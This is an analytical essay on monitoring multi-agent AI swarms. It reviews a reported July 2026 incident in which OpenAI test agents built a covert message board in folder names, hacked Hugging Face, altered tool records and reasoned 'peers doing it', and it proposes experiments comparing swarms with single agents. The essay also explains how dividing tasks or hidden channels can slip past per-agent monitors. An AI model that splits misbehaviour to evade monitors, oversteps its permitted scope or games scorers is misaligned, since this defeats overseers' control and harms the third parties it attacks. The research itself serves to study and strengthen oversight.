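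Delegation spreads the responsibility further. A manager agent might ask one agent to pay for the cleaning and another to pay for the repairs, knowing that the total would exceed the limit. The paying agents' traces would show only that they followed instructions. Any evidence of intent would be in the manager's trace. In a longer chain, each agent can pass on an instruction without the reason for it. The investigators of the July incident sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments that came from the same coordinator, some of them through other agents.

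A monitor that flags only the agent that carried out the final step can correctly detect misbehaviour but give a misleading explanation of it. Stopping that agent may achieve little if the coordinator can give the same job to another. A single agent's actions are in the same trace as its plan, if it wrote the plan down.

### Whether monitorability carries over to a group

Anderson argues that a group need not have the properties of its members, including monitorability and corrigibility (whether people can correct an agent or shut it down). He also argues that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. This is clearly possible, and the two payments are enough to prove it for per-agent monitoring. But a group can also be easy to monitor when its members are not, if their traces are uninformative separately but decisive together. An operator therefore can't use this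 general argument to predict how a particular swarm will differ from a single agent, and the evidence has to come from examples.

Anderson's clearest example of a monitoring failure is a hacking campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Its software divided the attacks into small technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and the agents lacked the wider context. The example fits the argument well because the evidence of the tasks' purpose lay in how they fitted together.

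The campaign is not a clean test of whether dividing the work hides misbehaviour, though, because the hackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part, and the same lie might have worked with a single agent. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, so the activity as a whole revealed something that the separate tasks had not. This supports looking at many tasks together, but the larger volume of activity also helped the defenders.

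The attack on Hugging Face is much weaker evidence about monitorability. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring during the evaluations that led to it, so the attack did not test whether a monitor would have caught the agents. In a preliminary test afterwards, OpenAI ran the reviewing model it offers to customers on a set of the agents' runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Those agents were not hiding a forbidden act from that reviewer by splitting it into harmless pieces. The incident better supports Anderson's other claims, that agents justified their behaviour by pointing to their peers and became more capable by sharing methods of attack.

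Anderson also cites an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs using public code repositories and accounts that other agents had created. This shows that agents can find channels nobody intended them to use. Monitoring might fail this way, but Anderson doesn't say whether a monitor read the copies' traces or missed anything.

Anderson's only direct experimental evidence about monitoring is therefore the result from Makins and colleagues, which he cites in a footnote. It concerns monitoring each agent separately, which Anderson says all current monitoring protocols do, as far as he knows. If he is right, developers are missing any evidence that shows up only across several agents' traces, even where a monitor reading those traces together could find it.

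## What did the July 2026 OpenAI agent incident show about monitoring a swarm?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a target program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and didn't intend them to communicate. But they all installed software through the same server, a package repository called Artifactory, and on July 8 some of them found they could leave messages there in folder names.

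According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents had used the resulting message board by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate their flags without using the vulnerability. But they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their traces and reject any flag they had obtained that way, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 apparently hoped to find information about the scorer or access to it through Hugging Face. On July 10, one agent found working access keys to Hugging Face accounts on the internet. By July 12, agents had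 administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What OpenAI was monitoring

OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity because the test was meant to measure the models' full abilities. The runs also lacked the model that reviews risky tool calls for customers. OpenAI had a chain-of-thought monitor at the time but had focused it on internal coding agents rather than research runs like these, and its account implies that the monitor wasn't running on these evaluations. Anderson's remark that OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring therefore fits the classifiers better than the chain-of-thought monitor. The incident doesn't show that a working monitor read the agents' traces and missed the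 attack.

However, OpenAI's security software was watching its computers and networks, and some staff had noticed odd behaviour as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
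| June 27 | Security software flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | After Artifactory crashed, responders found signs that an intruder had administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 19 | Security software flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the runs that day and linked them to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 |

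On June 27, two weeks before the breach, the responders had largely the right explanation, but the run continued. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or how significant it was. The failure was in the response to a correct alarm, so a more accurate monitor would not have fixed it.

The crash on July 4 also suggests that the number of agents made the misbehaviour easier to notice. So many agents were sending requests to Artifactory that the server failed, which prompted an investigation. A single agent might have used the same vulnerabilities for weeks without overloading the server.

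OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its expanded chain-of-thought monitoring flags something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In July, nearly 11 days passed between the first known message on the rebuilt server and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs.

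According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents had been discussing how to cheat since the night of July 8, and the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server came early on July 11. But nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed OpenAI's claim, because the outside investigators had agreed not to assess safeguards. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for the monitor, and with tens of thousands of agents, even a low rate per trace produces many false alarms. Under the new rules, any false alarm that takes more than half an hour to resolve will interrupt an experiment.

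OpenAI also plans for unauthorised coordination between agents to trigger escalation, but its description of the monitor doesn't mention reading several agents' traces together.

### The size of the record

OpenAI invited outside researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and with each visit they had more data and could process it faster.

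| Visit | Traces | Message-board entries | Maximum tokens per minute for AI analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | 40 million |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

The 1.2 million entries represent far fewer messages. A folder name holds only a short text, so an agent sharing a file had to split it into hundreds or thousands of pieces. About 87% of the entries are pieces of roughly 5,900 files. About 63,000 more are ordinary messages, and the investigators suspect most of the rest are also pieces of files. Greenblatt puts the total at over 70,000 messages and files.

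The traces were a much bigger burden, because many were millions of tokens long. OpenAI withheld the exact lengths, but if the average was 5 million tokens, the 1,300 traces totaled 6.5 billion. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 325,000 hours to read them, or more than 160 years of full-time work.

An AI reader limited to the original 40 million tokens a minute would have needed 2.7 hours to read all the traces once. The investigators eventually made twelve passes, each looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. Those passes would have taken more than 32 hours at the original limit, most of a two-day visit, but a little over three hours at the final limit of 400 million tokens a minute.

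The analysis used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free, or roughly $300 per trace after the search had narrowed tens of thousands of agents to the relevant ones. An operator might spend that much on a major incident but is unlikely to spend it on routine monitoring. However, much of the money went to reconstructing events, which a monitor doesn't have to do before it raises an alarm.

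### Errors by the AI readers

The investigators could not read so much text themselves, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed teams of other agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but had to rely substantially on the agents' judgement. Their published report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

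Some of the errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, but only three to six were real. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

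GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. This kind of error is worse than a random one because it always makes the agents look better than they were, and reading more traces with the same model won't correct it.

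The investigators also had reason to doubt the honesty of their AI readers, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any, and they worried that reading about colluding agents might encourage it to collude too. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the team didn't believe the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm this.

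These problems came from the length and volume of the text, and a single agent could cause them too. A person would need 250 hours to read a trace of 5 million tokens, so three people reading twelve hours a day for six days couldn't finish even one. Anyone investigating a single agent with a trace that long would also need an AI reader, and would have the same doubts about its accuracy and honesty. The investigators' trouble with their AI readers therefore doesn't show that a swarm is harder to monitor than a single agent that produces as much text.

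### Difficulties that came from having many agents

With a single agent, an investigator knows which trace to read. In this incident, OpenAI first chose about 285 traces by searching for signs of an intrusion, but these covered only a minority of the attack. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, found 15 about Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. After a more thorough search, OpenAI traced six. In a larger test, it could trace 25% of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack.

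A simple text search solved most of this problem. Before the third visit, OpenAI searched that week's traces for the message board's address and found 1,196 that contained it. Nobody had given the investigators a complete set on their first visit. The investigators then drew another random sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and the probable writer of six more, leaving one untraced. Having many agents did make it harder to find the right traces among tens of thousands, but only slightly once somebody knew what to search for.

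Working from an incomplete set also misled the investigators about who was in charge. "PHASEONE" appeared in many messages, and they took it for a stage of some large project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. One agent called PHASEONE had started the board, and a second agent with a similar name and the same task had taken over its work. The second agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

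The messages were also hard to understand on their own. The first one on the main board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". An agent was asking for ideas because its assigned bug was useless, since the target program threw away the bug's output. Greenblatt reports that other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The investigators had to get the context from the traces of the agents that wrote and read the messages. This is an example of the loss of readability that Anderson warned about, though the length limit on folder names probably contributed.

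A reader of the board also couldn't be sure who had written a message, since any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action it hadn't intended. The agents responded by signing important messages cryptographically, which would also help an investigator. By the end of that day, however, only 19 agents had published the keys needed to check signatures, and they had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. The full set of traces was much more useful because it let the investigators match almost any message to its writer. They found that each name usually belonged to a single agent.

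The investigators needed the time of each action to put the events in order, but the traces recorded only approximate start and end times. They looked for moments when an agent saw the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times by hiding each one in turn. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

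That is accurate enough to follow most of the attack, but not always to decide who was at fault. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. If another agent had objected at about that time, a one-minute timing error could have made it look as though the first agent had ignored the objection. OpenAI could have avoided most of this difficulty by recording the time of each action, so it came from poor record-keeping as well as the number of agents.

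Agents also communicated outside the main board. Some had set up another channel on Artifactory about five hours earlier, and others passed files through outside services or Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on Artifactory, and the investigators believe that only a small minority took place elsewhere. Most traces were also missing a small part, often because an agent's virtual computer had been reset, so the set of traces covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

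The agents had altered tool records in about 7% of the traces. A single agent might do the same, so this difficulty isn't specific to swarms.

### How openly the agents misbehaved

The incident was hard to reconstruct, but it might have been easy to notice, because many agents wrote plainly that they were doing something they shouldn't. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. A monitor could have understood statements like these without combining evidence from several traces.

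The 533 agents active on the board at the time of the attack had all been there for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, so someone who read three of their traces at random would almost certainly have come across an attacker, although some agents took part only briefly.

Sampling traces from all the agents in the evaluation would have been less efficient but still feasible. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, and a random sample of 85 traces would have included at least one attacker 95% of the time. A reviewer would then have had to find the attack within a trace that was perhaps millions of tokens long. A model could probably have done this, judging by OpenAI's preliminary test of its reviewing model, described earlier.

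Some agents did less conspicuous parts of the work. OpenAI describes one that read four files from a public Hugging Face dataset and never touched the company's servers directly. Other agents had stolen the files' contents from the servers and uploaded them. Reading a few public files looks harmless, so a monitor that saw only this agent's actions might not have flagged it. But a monitor that caught any of the agents that broke into the servers would have uncovered the same attack.

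None of the roughly 1,300 traces from the incident contains an attempt to alert a human. The few agents that considered it dropped the idea because reporting wasn't their task or they saw no easy way to do it. Some raised concerns on the message board instead. In one of Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, agents that had sabotaged each other left notes asking a person to intervene.

This evidence comes from agents that weren't trying hard to hide from people. They often looked for ways around automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about avoiding human detection. The investigators caution that their AI readers could have missed stronger cases. A swarm trying to escape its operators' notice might have left its reasons out of its chains of thought, or divided the attack so that more agents looked like the one that downloaded four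 files.

### The missing comparison

The incident can't show whether a swarm is harder to monitor than one agent, because OpenAI didn't run a single agent with the same total compute. The swarm's traces averaged 5 million tokens each and totaled about 6.5 billion, so a comparable single agent would have left one trace of about that total length. Investigators would still have needed AI to read it. They wouldn't have had to match messages to writers or combine separate timelines, but they would have had to find the important steps in a record more than a thousand times as long as the average trace in the swarm.

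A single agent might also have misbehaved. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board if they had a larger allowance of reasoning tokens, and that persistent agents were more likely to turn to forbidden methods the longer they worked on a task. A single agent with the whole swarm's allowance would have had far more time to turn to such methods, even without other agents to message.

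The traces also can't show how often a monitor would falsely flag harmless runs. OpenAI selected nearly all of them because they mentioned the message board or showed signs of the intrusion, so the set contains few ordinary, harmless runs.

Some of what the agents did also couldn't have happened in a single run. To learn how the scorer worked, several agents set up scripts that would send information to the board after the agents had submitted their answers and OpenAI had shut them down. Only agents that were still running could use this information. The investigators believe that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the group's results alone. A single agent with the same compute might therefore have misbehaved in different ways, which a monitor might have found easier or harder to catch for reasons unrelated to the number of traces.

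## What experiment would separate the number of agents from the volume of text?

The July incident included no single agent with the same compute, but adding one would not have settled the question. Total text T is the number of agents N times the average trace length L, so the two systems would have differed in both N and L. To separate the two effects, a research group would have to test several numbers of agents with several amounts of text. It would also have to switch cooperation on and off while holding N, T and L constant.

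### The grid

The table shows the average trace length, in tokens, for nine combinations.

| Agents (N) | T = 1 million | T = 10 million | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Cells in the same column have equal total text. Trace length is equal along the diagonals. For example, each trace is 1 million tokens long for one agent with 1 million tokens in total, 10 agents with 10 million, and 100 agents with 100 million. Another pair of cells matches at 100,000 tokens per trace, and another at 10 million. No two cells differ only in number of agents, only in total text, or only in trace length.

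The agents should do the same kind of work in every cell of the grid, such as small programming jobs that take about 10,000 tokens each and have automatic tests. A run of 1 million tokens then contains 100 jobs, and a run of 100 million contains 10,000. A single agent does the jobs one after another, while a group divides them equally. All agents should use the same model. A single agent can't keep 100 million tokens in its context, so its software will have to summarise older work, but the monitor should still get the full trace.

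Each group of 10 or 100 agents should run in two versions. In one, the agents are independent, with separate sandboxes and no way to read each other's output. In the other, they are a swarm, with a shared message board and shared files. Both versions have the same N, T and L, so none of the three can explain a difference between them.

This works only if messages count towards T, and they can use up most of it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for agents that each read everything the others wrote in the previous round. Over R rounds, N agents use as many tokens as

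NR + (R − 1) × N(N − 1) × r

separate attempts at the task, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes itself. With two rounds and r at 0.2, reading messages takes 47% of the tokens for 10 agents and 91% for 100. The larger swarm would have little left for the jobs. The researchers should therefore limit how many messages each agent reads.

The experiment could also include a placebo version, in which agents receive messages from an unrelated run. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used one in his debate experiment, replacing each message with text of the same length about a different question. On one task the placebo debate still used 48% more tokens than the real one, so researchers would need to check total tokens even when the messages match in length.

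### Cutting and merging the same text

A much cheaper control needs no new agent runs, because the monitor reads the existing traces in a different form. The researchers cut a single agent's trace into pieces and have the monitor score each piece separately. They also merge a swarm's traces into one timeline. For runs of 10 million tokens, this gives four readings:

| Who wrote the text | Read in parts | Read as one record |
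|---|---|---|
| One agent | 100 pieces of 100,000 tokens | The whole trace |
| 100 agents | 100 traces of 100,000 tokens | The merged timeline |

Each row uses the same text and changes only how the monitor reads it. Within a column, the monitor reads parts of the same length, and only the number of agents that wrote them changes.

Merging brings together reasoning that is scattered across several agents' traces. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, also describes the problem of scattered reasoning.

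How the records are split, merged and read could spoil the control. Every piece needs a copy of the original instructions, and neighbouring pieces should overlap so that a cut doesn't split an act. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that each internal message appears twice in a merged timeline, once as sent and once as received. The experimenters should label the second copy so that the monitor can skip it. If a record is too long for the monitor to read at once, the monitor needs a fixed procedure for reading it in segments and carrying notes forward.

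Splitting a long trace into chunks may help a monitor. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) screened long traces of AI agents doing machine-learning research in *Aligning Autoresearch*. In their pilot, GPT-5.6 Sol found the largest share of suspicious cases when it read each trace in eight chunks. They chose that setting for its detection rate alone, so it may also have raised more false alarms.

The three explanations predict different results. The table assumes that only one of them is true, that the false-positive rate per run is fixed, and that the monitor reads each trace separately unless otherwise noted in the row.

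| Change | Volume of text | Length of trace | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agents, equal total text | No change | Detection rises | Detection falls in swarms |
| More agents, equal trace length | Detection falls | No change | Detection falls in swarms |
| One agent's trace cut into pieces | No change | Detection rises | No change, unless the cuts separate the evidence |
| A swarm's traces merged | No change | Detection falls | Detection rises |
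| A swarm instead of independent agents | No change | No change | Detection falls |

If dividing the work exposes misbehaviour, for example because agents write incriminating messages, detection will rise in swarms instead of falling.

### Misbehaviour to look for

The test should use two kinds of ordinary misbehaviour. The first is reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. In one example from Li and colleagues, an agent that was supposed to make a language model run faster returned dummy text during the speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. The second is exceeding the permitted scope, such as opening files that the instructions put off limits.

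In every run, the experimenters could put the answers to ten of the jobs in a folder outside the permitted area. Opening the folder would exceed the agents' scope, and submitting the answers would be reward hacking. An independent agent would have to do both to cheat, while in a swarm one agent could find the answers and another could use them. The number of available answers would stay at ten because otherwise a run with 10,000 jobs would offer far more chances to cheat than a run with 100.

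Unprompted cheating may be rare. Li and colleagues' agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it, so the instructions here should name the permitted folders without mentioning cheating. *BenchShield* (2026), a system for protecting agent tests from cheating, collected only 456 labelled traces from more than 31,000 runs, although a run also needed complete files to be included.

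Researchers can instead plant misbehaviour, so they know exactly where it is. Li and colleagues had a model insert cheating commands into honest traces and then edit the later computer output to match. This is awkward with a swarm, because other agents might have reacted to the cheating. In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), researchers used a method better suited to swarms. They picked a random step, restarted the agent there with an instruction to make a certain kind of error, and let the run continue.

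Neither method shows how a swarm would divide its misbehaviour if left alone, because the researcher decides which agent does what. Planted cases are enough for the cut-and-merge control, but comparing swarms with independent agents requires misbehaviour that arises unprompted.

Planted cases can also be too easy to spot. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for auditing agents, required that no simple rule could find the planted faults from traces of the editing itself. One of its sets failed because the edit left a mark that a simple rule detected every time. A research group should run a similar check before testing any monitor.

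The swarm and the single agent should also succeed at the jobs about equally often, since an agent that keeps failing may be more likely to cheat. Cheating raises the measured success rate, so the researchers should compare success only on the jobs whose answers were not in the folder.

### What to measure

The main measure is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 5% per run. The monitor should get the same share of the agents' compute in every cell, say 10%, whether it reads traces separately or together. The experiment should use several monitors, because two of the seven Xu tested failed on long sessions and the other five did not.

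Time to detection shows whether an alarm would come early enough to help. Zhao and colleagues measure it by giving the monitor a growing portion of the trace. Researchers should report the delay both in tokens written since the misbehaviour and in hours, because a swarm writes much faster than a single agent.

Attribution accuracy is the share of detected cases in which the monitor names the right agent and step. A monitor can't name the wrong agent when there is only one, so only step accuracy can be compared between the single agent and the swarm. The right step is also harder to guess in a longer record. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports accuracy as a gain over a baseline that looks only at a step's position. If errors usually occur early, a monitor may score well by always choosing an early step, without reading the record.

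The correct step may be uncertain. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four leading models mark the first mistake in failed programming runs. Models from different families chose the same step in only 21 of 57 cases. The newest models also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. Labels should therefore come from planted cases or from people, and a monitor should get credit for choosing a step close to the labelled one.

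The cost per real case found is

(cost of the monitor + cost of checking alarms) / number of real cases found

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs contain misbehaviour, the monitor costs $5 per run, and checking an alarm costs $25. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor finds 40 real cases and raises about 48 false alarms. Finding each real case then costs about $180, or about $202 if the detection rate is 70%.

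### A regression on N and T

A regression can combine the results from all the cells. With D as the detection rate and logarithms to base 10, the simplest one is

logit(D) = a + b × log N + c × log T

The coefficient c is the effect of ten times as much text from the same number of agents. If c is −0.5, a detection rate of 80% falls to 71%. The coefficient b is the effect of ten times as many agents with the same total text, so it includes the effect of making each trace a tenth as long. The effect of ten times as many agents at the same trace length is b + c.

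If only volume matters, c is negative and b is zero. If only trace length matters, c is negative, b is positive, and they sum to zero. If the number of agents alone lowers detection, b is negative and c is zero.

These patterns are clear only when a single explanation is true. If shorter traces add 0.5 to b and dividing the work subtracts 0.5, b is zero and the result looks the same as if only volume mattered. More data would not separate the two effects. Demographers have the same problem when they try to separate the effects of age, year of birth and calendar year, because any two of these determine the third.

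The independent groups solve this problem. Let S be 1 for a swarm and 0 for independent agents or a single agent:

logit(D) = a + b × log N + c × log T + d × S + e × S × log N

The difference between a swarm and an independent group of the same size is d + e × log N. If this difference is negative, cooperation makes misbehaviour harder to detect when N, T and L are the same for both groups. If e is also negative, this effect grows with the number of agents.

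Straight lines may fit the data badly, which can change the conclusion. In *CatchBench*, Zhao and colleagues tested whether information about how the steps in a programming run depend on each other helps to predict failure. They scored detectors by how often they rank a random failed run above a random successful one. Adding this information appeared to raise the score by 0.147 when they adjusted for the size of the run with a straight line, but the gain disappeared when they used a flexible curve. Researchers comparing swarms with single agents should therefore check whether their conclusions change when they replace the straight lines for log N and log T with curves.

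### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the true detection rates in two conditions are 80% and 70%. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

misbehaving runs. A difference of five points, between 80% and 75%, would take about 1,090. Testing whether the effect of cooperation grows with the number of agents also takes more runs, because it compares four conditions. If detection is 80% in three of them and 70% in large swarms, each needs about 540.

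The cut-and-merge control needs fewer runs because the monitor reads each run in two ways. If the monitor catches misbehaviour only in the cut trace in 14% of runs and only in the uncut trace in 4%, about 140 runs are enough.

The unit of analysis is the run, since agents in the same swarm read each other's messages and may copy each other's misbehaviour. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, 100 agents provide about as much information as three independent ones. At that correlation, three swarms with a total of 290 misbehaving agents would provide about as much information as ten independent cases. The July attack on Hugging Face likewise counts as one case, although it had about 700 attackers.

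The experiment also needs harmless runs to measure the false-positive rate. With 290 of them, the researchers can measure a rate of 5% to within about 2.5 percentage points. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a point would take about 1,500 runs, so 5% is more practical here.

If agents misbehave without prompting in a third of runs, each condition needs 870 runs. Each column of the grid has five conditions: one single agent, and two group sizes with and without cooperation. The columns for 1 million and 10 million tokens would together take about 48 billion tokens, and the last column would take another 435 billion. At Anthropic's price of $20 per million output tokens, that is up to $1 million for the first two columns and $8.7 million for the last, not counting the cost of rereading history. A research group could start with the first two columns, which still include two pairs of cells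 with equal trace length, and use a cheaper model.

The number of runs is realistic for short tasks. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* generated 1,200 failed runs for each of four combinations of mathematics problems and multi-agent design, but it did so by planting errors, and the problems were far shorter than a run of 10 million tokens.

### Datasets that already exist

No existing collection of traces can replace these runs, because nobody can switch cooperation on or off in a finished trace. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) simulated two multi-agent systems for a similar reason, since the traces in the public benchmark it used could only be replayed.

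HackBench, which Li and colleagues built from their research agents' traces, is one collection that could serve for the cut-and-merge control. It contains 169 single-agent runs with reward hacking, more than the 140 in the example above. The median run is over a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. Claude Opus 5, the best of eight monitors, found an average of 73% of the hacking commands, and 70% of the commands it flagged were real hacks. Both figures could therefore rise or fall if a monitor read the runs in a different way. But the collection has no harmless runs, so a research group would have to add some to measure false positives.

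METR's MALT includes harmless runs but no swarms. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines MALT with ten other collections. Its four strongest monitors with full results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and another set of tool-using agents than on the remaining sources. The sources differed in tasks and types of cheating as well as trace length, so length may not explain the gap. *RH-Detect* also leaves out traces of more than 32,000 tokens, a limit that would exclude most of the grid.

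The multi-agent collection Who&When contains only failures, and some of its labels are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 26 of the collection's 58 Magentic-One runs hit the same crash. A content filter rejected a call, and the software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The labels still attribute these failures to an agent. This also weakens the evidence about trace length that Zhang and colleagues drew from those 58 runs.

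Who&When Pro comes closest, because it has both single-agent and multi-agent runs with planted errors. Each error follows an exact replay of the start of a successful run. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which used the collection to test a method for finding errors, kept 1,750 multi-agent runs and left out the single-agent runs because attribution was already almost perfect on them. This difference may mean that errors are harder to locate when there are several agents, even in short traces, but it could also arise because naming the agent is trivial when there is only one, or because the tasks differ. Zhao and colleagues note that the published data don't identify which failures came from the same original run, so a researcher can't tell how many independent cases there are.

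### Results for and against an effect of number

The strongest evidence for a separate effect would be a lower detection rate in swarms than in independent groups with the same N, T and L, with the gap widening from 10 agents to 100. The gap should appear with several monitors but not with placebo messages. If it disappears when the monitor reads the merged timeline, operators can solve the problem by pooling traces. If it remains, dividing the work has made the record harder to interpret.

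Neither a fall in detection as total text increases nor a higher rate of misbehaviour in swarms would be evidence that the number of agents affects how hard they are to monitor.

Failing to find a separate effect of the number of agents is not enough to show that there isn't one. With 290 misbehaving runs per condition and detection rates near 80%, the measured difference is uncertain by about 6.5 percentage points either way, so the experiment could miss a real gap of five points. Reducing the uncertainty to five points would take about 490 runs per condition. If the gap between swarms and independent groups then stayed close to zero at both 10 and 100 agents, any large effect of number would be unlikely for that model, those tasks and those monitors.
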